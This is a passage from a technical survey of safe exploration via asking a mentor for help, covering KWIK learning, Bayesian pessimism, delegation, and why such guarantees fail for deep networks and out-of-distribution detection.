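The follow-up paper *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, treating the larger spot as the mentor treated the smaller one lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, size alone is a poor measure of similarity, and the assumption needs a better one.

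Even with this assumption, an agent can be almost certain to fail while the mentor never does. Suppose the inputs are a million random numbers between 0 and 1, and L = 1. Divide the range into 10,000 equal sections, and flip a coin for each to decide which of two actions is safe there. The wrong action's risk of catastrophe is zero at the edges of a section and at most 1 in 20,000 at its midpoint, so it satisfies local generalization. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. In the others it has to guess, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. Plaut, Zhu and Russell use this construction to prove that if the share of inputs on which an algorithm asks for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible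 value.

The construction allows the mentor's policy to be arbitrarily complicated. The positive result rules this out by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone or VC dimension. In the VC case, it also assumes that the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region. The agent then does the following in each round.

1. An ordinary online learner, trained on the mentor's past answers, proposes an action.
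2. The agent searches its stored inputs for the nearest one on which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the nearest is farther away than a threshold r, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and stores the input with the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

It also asks in a small share of rounds chosen at random, to keep correcting the online learner.

The online learner limits how often the proposed action differs from the mentor's, and the distance test limits the loss from each mistake to Lr. With a million inputs between 0 and 1, the follow-up's settings give r = 0.001 and about 32,000 random queries. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the dimension of the policy class, the agent makes about 32 mistakes, each losing at most 0.001L, so its regret is about 0.03L. The distance test adds only a few thousand queries.

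This agent isn't a KWIK learner, because it makes mistakes and relies on local generalization to limit the harm they do. Without local generalization, any departure from the mentor's action might be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid mistakes altogether, as a KWIK learner does. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that avoiding all mistakes can require excessive queries, even if the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are well spread out.

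The guarantee is weak when inputs have many dimensions, because the agent needs advice near every place it might end up. For n dimensions, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) in the follow-up, and so is the share of rounds with a query. With ten dimensions and a million rounds, the agent would ask in more than half of them. To bring the share down to 1%, it would need 10⁴⁴ rounds. (The 2024 paper has slightly different rates, with lower regret but more queries.)

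### From single decisions to irreversible dynamics

The 2024 model compares the agent with the mentor on the same inputs. If the agent has driven a car to a point where even the mentor would crash, the mentor's score falls too, so the comparison understates the harm from the agent's mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues avoid this by starting the mentor and the agent from the same state and letting each follow its own path. If the mentor reaches a state that earns 1 forever and the agent reaches one that earns 0 forever, the agent's regret is T − 1.

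The setting is an MDP with possibly infinitely many states, no resets and irreversible transitions. Local generalization now applies to the transition probabilities, so following the mentor's advice from a nearby state leads to nearly the same distribution of next states. The algorithm stays the same. The agent never observes payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever the payoffs are, and its catastrophe guarantee holds for all suitable payoff functions at once. The proof chooses payoffs that measure how far the agent's states drift from those the mentor would reach, so the guarantee implies that the total drift is small. Drifting can reduce the reward by at most about T. Regret in the MDP is then at most T + 1 times the catastrophe regret, which is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This grows more slowly than T, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's.

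The agent needs a reliable measure of distance between states. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs. They describe detecting such inputs as a major open problem and don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

### Pessimism and delegation

A Bayesian agent can be cautious without a measure of distance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that assigns a probability to each of a countable set of world-models and updates these probabilities as it observes more. At every step it selects models, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds β, then picks the policy with the best worst-case return across those models. Suppose the robot at the cliff assigns 97% probability to a model in which the ground continues. With β = 0.95 it selects only that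 model and steps forward, but with β = 0.99 it also selects the model with the cliff, so it stays.

To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent randomly draws a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It asks the mentor when the mentor's return in that world would exceed the agent's own worst-case return by more than a random margin, or when the agent's worst-case return is zero.

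Cohen and Hutter prove that, with β close enough to 1, this agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event that a program can recognize within set computing limits. The event might be a disaster nobody thought to specify. The proof uses a copy of the true world-model in which all reward stops once the event happens. Until then, the copy makes the same predictions as the true model, so no observation can favor the true model over it. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent keeps, and any policy about to cause the event has a worst-case return of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks.

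The chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the copy's initial probability. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. The agent also leaves harmless and beneficial novelties for the mentor to try first. In the long run its policy performs at least as well as the mentor's and the probability of asking goes to zero, but Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long this takes. Computing the agent's beliefs is also intractable unless the set of models is very simple. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a similar safety guarantee for a Bayesian agent, along with sublinear regret relative to its best mentor, but leaves computable approximations to future work.

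Kosoy's agent considers a finite number of hypotheses. Each consists of an MDP with finitely many states and a policy for the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take an optimal action with at least some minimum probability in every state. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under *every* remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent treats the action as safe. If not, it delegates the choice to the advisor, which Kosoy writes as ⊥. This is the enumeration test from KWIK learning, applied to whether an action is safe. But the agent also drops hypotheses that have merely become improbable, so it can be wrong about which actions are safe.

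At the cliff, one forward step by the advisor would show that the ground ahead is solid, because this advisor never enters a trap. Staying put is weaker evidence. If the advisor would step forward at least 10% of the time on solid ground, 44 delegations in which it stays put lower the probability of solid ground from 50% to below 1%. The agent can eventually do much better than an advisor who acts optimally only occasionally. The number of delegations grows with (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so planning 10,000 times further ahead takes about ten times as many delegations.

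| | Possible environments | What the mentor must be like | What the agent achieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues | MDPs with infinitely many states, in which advice carries over to nearby states | Follows a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Average reward approaching the mentor's | Queries rise steeply with the number of dimensions |
| Cohen and Hutter | Any in a countable set of world-models | Follows a policy from a countable set | At least the mentor's value in the long run; probably never the first to cause a given event | Intractable, with no time limit |
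| Kosoy | A finite number of MDPs with finitely many states | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | Nearly optimal reward | Bounds grow with the number of hypotheses |

All three need some form of realizability. The Bayesian agents must give the true environment a positive probability from the start. The agent that uses distances needs no model of the environment, but the mentor's policy must be in its policy class.

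### KWIK learning in AI-safety research

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses KWIK learning under the heading "inductive ambiguity identification". The problem is to train a system to notice when its training data don't determine how to classify an input, and to ask a person only then. The agenda illustrates this with a parable in which an army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network learns to recognize brightness instead, because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one.

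Both "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" fit such data. A KWIK learner with both hypotheses would answer ⊥ for an American tank in sunshine, and a person would supply the label. If the learner had only the brightness hypothesis, it would label the tank "Soviet" without asking.

The agenda's goal is guarantees of the form "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", and few methods offer anything like that. Most results on learners that request labels assume that later inputs resemble the training data, which fails if, for instance, the Soviets start disguising their tanks to fool the classifier. Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that contains the right one perhaps 95% of the time, which is too weak if a single error could be disastrous. It also needs a similar assumption about the inputs, whereas a KWIK guarantee does not.

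Taylor and colleagues also point out that efficient KWIK learners exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions with few dimensions, and that these learners depend on realizability. Agnostic KWIK learning may need exponentially many labels even for linear functions. Taylor and colleagues suggest looking for learners that can handle richer classes, including neural networks, and for ones that detect when none of their hypotheses fits the world.

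*Reliable prediction* (jessicat, 2016), a wiki page, applies the idea to predicting how a person would answer questions. The learner combines 100 experts, at least one of which is good, much as the noisy-union algorithm does, and the person supplies the answer after each ⊥. Even in this small case, the person might have to answer on the order of 370,000 questions, by the noisy-union bound with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

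MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk on the agenda, says more bluntly that realizability fails because a system's hypotheses have to fit inside the system, so the universe won't be among them. The talk proposes a weaker condition, that the system's prior must give every function at least a fixed fraction of the probability that some better, unknown prior gives it. Early results suggested that a learner could then avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some cases. The condition requires a partly correct distribution instead of a single correct hypothesis, though it doesn't solve the problem of a universe too large to represent.

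### When the mentor is wrong, late or out of their depth

An agent that matches its mentor inherits the mentor's failures. A mentor who avoids a catastrophe with probability 99.99% per round has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without such a mentor it may be better to avoid the application. This answer is reasonable for surgery, where surgeons have track records, but less so for situations that nobody has faced before.

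Bad advice can also corrupt what the agent learns. In simulations for *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), an expert who mostly acted at random was of no use to the learner in the worst case. An adversarial expert could convince the learner that it was in a different world, making it do worse than it would have with no expert. If the advisor to Kosoy's agent even once takes an action that it should never take, the agent assigns the true hypothesis probability zero and discards it.

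In all these models, the mentor answers before anything else happens. But if a backup driver takes three seconds to respond, a car at 30 metres per second travels 90 metres in that time, and the input has changed. So the agent needs something safe to do while it waits, or it has to recognize unfamiliar situations before it reaches them. Help can also come afterwards if a person can undo the damage. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) trains agents to avoid states they can't leave on their own and to request help if they enter one. A person can put back an object that a robot arm has pushed off a table, but this kind of help comes too late for a robot that has fallen off a cliff.

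A mentor may also fail to understand the situation. Cohen and Hutter warn against relying on mentors to intervene, because a mentor may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one the mentor would never have taken by accident. Their own agent only needs the mentor to choose an action, not judge the agent's plan, and a careful person can often do something sensible without understanding every alternative. This helps less if the agent has already created circumstances that are new to the mentor too. The mentor might then be the one who should answer "I don't know", but none of these models allows for that.

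If no mentor is available, the agent can still decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that may abstain in each round and already has a policy that works well on familiar inputs but behaves unpredictably elsewhere. When inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a cautious rule achieves sublinear regret. The regret bound depends on how often inputs are far from familiar ones and grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But if every input is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot safely find out where acting would be beneficial, and sublinear regret is impossible.

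## Why the guarantees do not carry over to deep networks

The learners in the previous sections can recognize what their data leave open because their hypothesis classes are small or regular enough to check, unlike those of deep neural networks. Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next. Stochastic gradient descent trains the network by adjusting the weights and offsets in many small steps, each of which reduces the error on a few examples.

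Realizability is a fairly mild assumption for large networks because they can represent so many functions, but this flexibility also causes most of the other conditions to fail.

### A class that fits any labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, after replacing all the labels with random ones. A network with 1,649,402 parameters (weights and offsets) fitted every training label but classified only 9.78% of test images correctly, no better than chance. When trained on the correct labels with the same settings, it again fitted every training label and classified 85.75% of test images correctly.

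They also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can produce any set of outputs on n inputs with d components. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, and gives each input a unit that switches on just before it. Each unit has no effect on earlier inputs, so one can set the output weights one at a time, in order along the line.

With 1,649,402 parameters, such a network can fit any labels on 823,165 images of CIFAR size. A KWIK learner that considered every such network possible could only memorize the labels of the first 823,165 different images, answering ⊥ on each new one even if it differed from an earlier image by a single pixel. It would also have no finite KWIK bound, because the parameters can take infinitely many values and no infinite class of yes-or-no functions has a finite bound.

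### Preferences that the version space ignores

The same network fitted both the correct and the random labels, so the hypothesis class can't explain why it did well on test images. Part of the explanation must be which of the many fitting functions training finds. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use a standard distinction between a restriction bias, which excludes some functions, and a preference bias, which favours some of the remaining functions over others. The version-space test uses only restrictions, so a function that training would never find counts as much as the one it returns, as long as both fit the data.

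A KWIK learner has good reason not to prefer one solution that fits its data over another. Zhang and colleagues point out that for linear models, stochastic gradient descent leads to a solution with small weights. The least-squares agent in the navigation example also favored small weights. It chose the shortest of the weight vectors [1, 2 − s, s] that fitted its data, so it never tried the cheapest route.

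Limiting the length of the weight vector would turn the preference into a restriction. With a limit of 1.8, s must lie between about 0.65 and 1.35. The top route then costs at least 13.3, so the agent "knows" that the middle route, which costs 13, is cheaper. But the true vector, [1, 2, 0], has a length of 2.24, so the limit excludes it and the agent is wrong without any warning. A limit of 2.24 or more would keep the true vector in the class, but the data don't determine which limit is right.

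The same difficulty arises for networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that classical learning theory has theorems linking the simplicity of a *class* of functions to good performance on new data, but none for the simplicity of an *individual* function, such as small weights. They think calling the preference for such functions "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle.

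*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes attempts to obtain useful error bounds from additional information, such as the size of the weights, the geometry of the data or the bias of the training algorithm. One approach, PAC-Bayes, starts from a probability distribution that favors some networks over others, and its bound loosens as training moves further from that distribution. It has produced informative bounds for networks trained on MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset. Like other PAC guarantees, however, these bounds limit only the average error on inputs from the same source as the training data.

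### A single ReLU unit

Restricting the class to small networks doesn't solve the problem either. Consider a single ReLU unit,

f(x) = max(0, θ · x + b),

where the input x has d components and length at most 1, and ‖θ‖² + b² is at most R². Li, Foster and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of this class, which counts how many inputs in a row can still be undetermined, is at least

(R/(4ε))^(d/2).

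For R = 1, ε = 0.05 and d = 20, that is 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. A noise-free linear function of 20 inputs needs only 20 ⊥ answers.

The proof uses units that are zero on most inputs. For a unit vector u, the function ½ max(0, u · x − 0.9) equals 0.05 at x = u and, among inputs of length 1, is positive only within about 26 degrees of u. Suppose the true function is zero everywhere, and an adversary presents a series of directions that are all at least 26 degrees apart. Each time, the learner observes an output of 0, which rules out such a unit for that direction but not for any direction still to come. The output at each new direction could therefore be 0 or 0.05, so a learner that has to be accurate to within 0.02 must answer ⊥ every time. This is the same problem as the 20-switch lock, with directions instead of switch settings.

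So many directions fit because the sphere has many dimensions. In a plane, at most 13 directions can all be at least 26 degrees apart. In 20 dimensions, the region within 26 degrees of a given direction covers only about one part in 72 million of the sphere. Another direction can be added as long as the regions around the chosen ones leave any part of the sphere uncovered, so at least 72 million fit. The formula's 9.8 million is a simpler and more cautious estimate. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 components, the formula gives a number with 1,074 digits.

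Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that the dimension grows exponentially. (They give an exponent of d − 1, but their proof needs directions about √(2ε) apart, not ε, which roughly halves the exponent and agrees with the other result.)

The exponential bound comes from the flat part of the ReLU. If the slope of the nonlinear function always lies between two positive numbers μ and L, the eluder dimension is at most of order d(L/μ)² log(RL/ε), which is proportional to d. A "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero, meets this condition. But Dong and colleagues note that a two-layer network can combine leaky units to make an ordinary ReLU, so the exponential bound still applies to two-layer leaky networks.

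Not every nonlinear class has this problem. The parities of 20 switches from the section on KWIK bounds have an eluder dimension of only 20. Yet Li, Foster and colleagues show that writing them as linear functions followed by any single increasing nonlinearity requires at least 1,023 dimensions.

### Searching for a bump that isn't there

The difficulty doesn't come only from KWIK's ban on mistakes. A learner that always predicted 0 would be right in nearly all directions, but if the output is a reward, the agent has to find the bump. Dong and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs exponentially many tries to do so in the worst case.

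They also show that an optimistic agent can waste exponentially many tries even if the true reward is linear. In their example, the agent chooses a direction a and considers rewards of the form

(1/64) θ₁ · a + α max(0, θ₂ · a − 31/32),

with α between 0 and 1. In truth α = 0, so there is no bump, and the best possible reward is 1/64. A bump could be worth 1/32, however, so the agent keeps trying directions where one might be. Each try rules out bumps only within about 14 degrees. An agent that knew the reward was linear could learn it from d observations.

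KWIK-Rmax relies on the same optimism. With networks as hypotheses, it could explore for an impractically long time merely because its class allows rewards that don't exist. Dong and colleagues' algorithm does without this optimism and aims only for a local maximum, a choice that small changes can't noticeably improve. This takes far fewer observations, but the algorithm may miss a much better choice elsewhere.

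### Agreement that nobody can check

Even if a restricted class of networks had a small KWIK bound, the learner would still have to check whether all the networks that fit its data agree on a new input. For linear functions, one matrix summarizes all the functions that fit the data, but training a network produces only one of the networks that fit.

A learner can look for a disagreement by adding the new input to the training data with a different label and training again. If this produces a network in the class that fits all the data, the learner should output ⊥. But if training fails, such a network may still exist, because gradient descent doesn't always find the best weights. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that the label is determined, and a KWIK learner needs that proof before it can predict a label.

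The amount of computation is also prohibitive. KWIK-Rmax queries its learners on every state–action pair at every step. For the LEGO robot's grid, that would require roughly 36,000 retraining runs before each action.

The problem arises even with a single layer. *Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) analyses an algorithm that picks the most optimistic function among those that fit the data well. The paper notes that this search is difficult without further assumptions, but that a standard approximation makes it manageable for models such as logistic regression. For the unrestricted class of large networks, checking whether the fitting networks agree on a new input is easy but useless, because they disagree on practically every one.

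### Confidence far from the data

A classification network computes a score f_k for each class k and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, e^(f_k) divided by the sum of e^(f_r) over all classes r. People often call the highest of these probabilities the network's confidence. One could try to replace the version-space test with a confidence threshold, so that the network answers ⊥ whenever its confidence is below, say, 99%.

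*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this rule fails far from the data. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and as long as no unit switches, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. There are finitely many on–off patterns, and along any straight line outward from the origin, the pattern eventually stops changing. Beyond that point, the gap between the top score and the others generally grows linearly with distance, and the confidence approaches 100%.

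For example, suppose there are two classes, and one score exceeds the other by 0.1t − 2 at distance t along such a line. The confidence is 50% at t = 20, 95% at t = 50 and 99.97% at t = 100. Under the 99% rule, the network would answer at every distance of 66 or more. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only moves this point further out.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes have scores with the same slope in any linear region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, since training would hardly ever produce exactly equal slopes.

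The learner in the section on realizability that answered 1,000 when the correct output was 2 also extrapolated along a straight line, but its answer would have been right if the true function had been in its class. A network's confident answer can be wrong even when the true function is in its class, because other networks fit the same data and give a different answer at the same point.

By contrast, the KWIK learner for noisy linear functions always outputs ⊥ on sufficiently distant inputs, because its measure of uncertainty, ‖Qx‖, doubles when x doubles. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks also have low confidence far from the training inputs. Their scores are weighted sums of terms e^(−γr²), where r is the distance to a training input, so all the scores approach zero there. With ten classes, γ = 1 and weights that differ between any two classes by at most 10 in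 total, the confidence is between 9% and 11% for every input at least 2.16 from all the training inputs.

A ReLU network can also be made less confident far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) does this by adding an extra class that provably dominates the original ones there. The method does not address undetermined inputs near the data, such as 5 degrees in the cold-store example.

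Distance also matters less for inputs such as images, because pixel values have fixed limits. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to such inputs, though networks can be overconfident on images too.

Confidence also doesn't distinguish ignorance from chance, even on familiar inputs. A KWIK learner that has observed thousands of flips of a fair coin has learned that the probability of heads is about 0.5. A classifier that outputs 50% may have learned the same thing, or it may have no relevant data.

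### No label after "I don't know"

Unlike a learner in the KWIK protocol, a deployed network usually gets no label when it declines to answer. If its weights stay fixed and it abstains on an image, it will abstain every time that image appears. No limit on the number of ⊥ answers can then hold for all sequences of inputs, however good the test for abstaining is.

Sometimes a person does supply the label, as a doctor might after a system refers an X-ray. In a noise-free version space, a new label only removes hypotheses, so the learner never loses an answer it already knows. But training a network on the new label changes weights that also affect its other answers, so a correct answer may become wrong. The network would need retraining on its old data as well, and even that wouldn't guarantee that all its earlier answers stay the same.

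### Very wide networks as kernel methods

One reply to these objections is that extremely wide networks are much simpler than they look. As a network gets wider, training can fit the data with smaller changes to each weight. In the limit of infinite width, the output is a linear function of these changes. The network then behaves like a kernel method with a fixed kernel, called the neural tangent kernel.

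This makes it possible to use the variance test for Gaussian processes from the section on KWIK algorithms. Li, Foster and colleagues note that for kernel methods, the eluder dimension is equivalent to the *information gain*, which measures how much n observations can reduce the uncertainty about the function. If the noise has variance 1, the information gain is the largest possible value of

½ ln det(I + K),

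where K is the matrix of kernel values between the n inputs.

An observation at an input with variance v adds ½ ln(1 + v) to the information. If the learner answers ⊥ whenever v is at least 0.1, each ⊥ adds at least 0.048. With 20 features and inputs of length at most 1, n observations can add at most 10 ln(1 + n/20) in total. This maximum is less than 0.048n once n exceeds about 770, so the learner can answer ⊥ at most about 770 times. A kernel with infinitely many features also gives a finite limit if its information gain grows slowly enough.

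The reply restores a computable test and a limit on ⊥ answers, but it makes two strong assumptions. The first is realizability again, because the kernel must be able to represent the true function without very large weights. The second is that the information gain is small. Dong and colleagues point out that for their hard ReLU example, a closely related measure of the kernel's complexity should grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, since otherwise a kernel algorithm could find the bump faster than is possible for any algorithm.

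A fixed kernel also leaves out much of what makes deep networks useful. It determines which images count as similar before training starts, whereas ordinary networks learn features from the data. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) covers both fixed kernels and learned features by letting the kernel change during training. It explains that networks can fit noisy labels and still predict well because the noise ends up in directions that don't affect predictions on test inputs. This helps with ordinary test data, but an adversary could choose an input on which those directions do matter, and an agent could encounter one in a new part of its environment.

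### A KWIK learner on fixed features

Another approach is to train a network, remove its last layer and feed the outputs of the layer below, as fixed features, to a linear KWIK learner. If that layer has 512 units, the noise-free learner answers ⊥ at most 512 times. With noise and an accuracy of 0.1, the n³/ε⁴ bound is about 1.3 trillion ⊥ answers, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the inputs can't depend on the noise, the bound is about 51,000. The news-recommendation algorithm LinUCB shows that linear measures of uncertainty on fixed features can be useful in practice.

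This also largely solves the problem of confidence far from the data. Along a line outward from the origin, the feature vector φ of a ReLU network eventually either grows in proportion to distance or stops changing. If it grows, so does ‖Qφ‖, and the learner answers ⊥. If it stops changing, the learner can't distinguish the distant input from a closer one.

The approach requires the true output to be a linear function of the features. This requirement fails if a new input has the same features as a familiar one that needs a different answer, a problem researchers call *feature collapse*.

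Suppose a network learns to tell edible white mushrooms from poisonous red ones. Colour alone is enough to separate them, so training does little to preserve other information. Suppose the only remaining feature is redness, and the network is then given a death cap, a pale and deadly mushroom that wasn't in the training data. The death cap has the same redness as the edible mushrooms, so the linear learner calculates that its data fully determine the answer and predicts "edible". No test applied to the features can prevent this error, because the network has already discarded the difference between the mushrooms.

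In KWIK terms, realizability fails because no function of redness gives the right answer for both kinds of mushroom. Features that keep more information, such as stem shape and gill colour, would make collapse less likely. But each additional independent feature can require another ⊥, and a feature obvious to a person may still be missing.

The features also have to stay fixed. If the network keeps training, the matrix Q describes how well the data covered the old features. A direction that was well covered before may now mean something different, so the learner has to recompute Q from the stored inputs. The limit on ⊥ answers no longer applies across the whole run, because each change of features can make old inputs undetermined again.

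### Whether the worst case matters

The bounds on ReLU units assume the worst possible inputs, and they may overstate how much an agent needs to know. Suppose action 0 always gives a reward of 1, and a million other actions each give a reward of either 0 or 0.5. The eluder dimension is a million, because each of the other rewards is independent of the rest. But an agent that knows the hypothesis class can take action 0 forever without learning any of the other rewards.

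Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation*, capture this difference with the *dissimilarity dimension*. It considers only actions that would be good enough if some hypothesis were true. In this example that leaves only action 0, so the dimension is 1. It is never much larger than the eluder dimension and can be far smaller. They use it to bound how often a learner makes a choice that falls short of a target reward by more than ε. The learner may remain ignorant about everything else, so the bound helps an agent that only has to choose well, but not a KWIK learner that has to answer questions about any action. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that several studies have found eluder-based guarantees too loose.

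Bakhtiari and colleagues show that the difficulty can also shrink as learning progresses. They study logistic models, which predict a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ · x)), with a weight vector θ of length at most S. Like a ReLU, this function is almost flat when θ · x is very negative. The eluder dimension of the loss in their analysis can grow exponentially with S, but the constant in their lower bound is so small that the growth becomes noticeable only when S is in the thousands.

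If one counts only models close to the true one, the dimension is at most of order d log(1 + S²/ε), with no exponential factor. When S = 10, a model counts as close only if its expected loss exceeds the true model's by at most about 1/264,000. Getting that close can still add a lot of regret, because the regret bound contains a term proportional to e^S, but this term grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so it matters less in longer runs. The result covers models with one layer, assumes realizability, and bounds regret rather than the error of each prediction.

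Natural data may also be easier because they vary in far fewer ways than their number of components suggests. If 20-component inputs all lie in a four-dimensional subspace, the lower bound for a ReLU unit falls from 9.8 million to 25. This doesn't prove that 25 ⊥ answers are enough, but it removes the argument that millions are necessary. But this argument depends on new inputs staying in that subspace. An agent that explores, or a camera that develops a fault, can produce inputs outside it, and those are often the inputs on which the learner most needs to answer ⊥.

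## Substitutes used with deep networks and how well they detect ignorance

Nobody can run the KWIK test on a large network, but people who deploy one still want a warning when it lacks the information to answer. Each substitute they use imitates one part of the test. Some make a network's answers more reliable on average, but none guarantees accuracy on every input the network answers.

### A few networks in place of the version space

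An ensemble is a set of networks, often about five, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The system abstains when their predictions disagree. This is the enumeration test applied to five hypotheses instead of the whole version space. If two members fit the data but disagree about an input, the data don't determine the output for that input. But even if all five agree, other networks that fit the data may disagree with them.

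Suppose 1,000 settings of the 20-switch lock have all left it shut. For any new setting, exactly one of the 1,047,576 remaining hypotheses predicts that the lock will open. An ensemble of five hypotheses drawn at random has about a 1 in 210,000 chance of including that one, so it almost always predicts that the lock will stay shut, whereas a KWIK learner would output ⊥.

Ensembles are better at detecting inputs that divide the version space more evenly. If half of the hypotheses predict each label, five random members all agree only about 6% of the time. If only a tenth of the hypotheses predict one of the labels, all five agree 59% of the time. An ensemble would need 459 members to include a member of a 1% minority 99% of the time. Real ensembles are probably less varied than random draws, because the same training method tends to produce similar functions each time.

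An ensemble can, however, separate ignorance from chance, which a single network's confidence can't do. If two networks both give a coin a 50% chance of heads, they both model the outcome as random. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty comes from not knowing which network is right. The usual measure of this ignorance is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, which is 0 bits in the first case and about 0.92 bits in the second.

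Epistemic neural networks, which Ian Osband and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2021, get a similar effect from one network. The network takes an extra random input, called an epistemic index, and each value of the index gives a somewhat different prediction function. Comparing predictions for a hundred values takes much less computation than training a hundred networks. This samples functions that fit the data, but nothing ensures that the sample includes the functions whose predictions disagree.

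More training data can make methods that measure uncertainty about a model's weights worse at spotting unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on fixed features to sort images into airplanes, dogs and trucks. The classifier kept a probability distribution over its weights. As the number of training images grew, this distribution narrowed, and the classifier became worse at flagging images of other things. They conclude that uncertainty about the weights is the wrong quantity to measure.

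In KWIK terms, the narrowing should happen, since more data leave fewer hypotheses. The problem is that every function in the hypothesis class labels a picture of a horse as an airplane, a dog or a truck. Even a perfect ensemble would give no warning if all its members agreed on one of those labels.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Other methods try to detect that an input is unlike the training data. Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018 to help agents explore, uses a network with fixed random weights. A second network learns to reproduce its outputs on inputs the agent has encountered. When the second network's error is large, the input is probably new, and the agent gets a bonus for reaching it.

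This resembles the memorization algorithm, except that the second network also does well on inputs similar to those it has seen. The score doesn't depend on labels, so it can't show whether the data determine the right answer. The error also isn't guaranteed to be large wherever a KWIK learner would answer ⊥.

For classifiers, the common out-of-distribution scores measure either how far an input's features are from those of the training data or how unsure the network is about the label. Li, Lu and colleagues tested both. In one experiment, they trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. They scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far its features are from each class, allowing for how widely the features normally vary. The distance was larger for a dog than for a familiar image in only 53.7% of comparisons, where guessing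 would give 50%. The network had not learned features that separate dogs from cats, which is the same feature collapse as in the mushroom example.

Li, Lu and colleagues applied confidence scores to 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Networks also have low confidence on familiar photographs that show several objects, because more than one label can be right. The scores barely separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones.

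A better score can't fully solve this, because the features lack some of the necessary information. To measure how much is missing, the team trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector couldn't be trained this way without knowing the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet images, the classifier ranked more than 5% of pairs wrongly on a hard test. Larger models and more varied training data helped, but slowly.

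Training on examples of strange inputs helps mainly if later strange inputs resemble those examples. In one test, a network was trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then correctly put bottles and cans in that category but failed to put hamsters and mice there. In another test, a network was trained to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of outlier images. This improved detection of unfamiliar inputs on most benchmarks but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects under changed conditions, such as noisy images.

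These tests measure whether a model can tell where an input came from, while a KWIK learner only has to know the answer. A language model in the same study judged with 96.3% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar sentence pairs also accepted over 95% of those from another collection, SNLI. This counts as a detection failure, but SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have been right about many of those pairs. The failure on the pictures of dogs is more serious, because "airplane", "cat" and "truck" are all wrong labels for a dog.

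### Conformal methods

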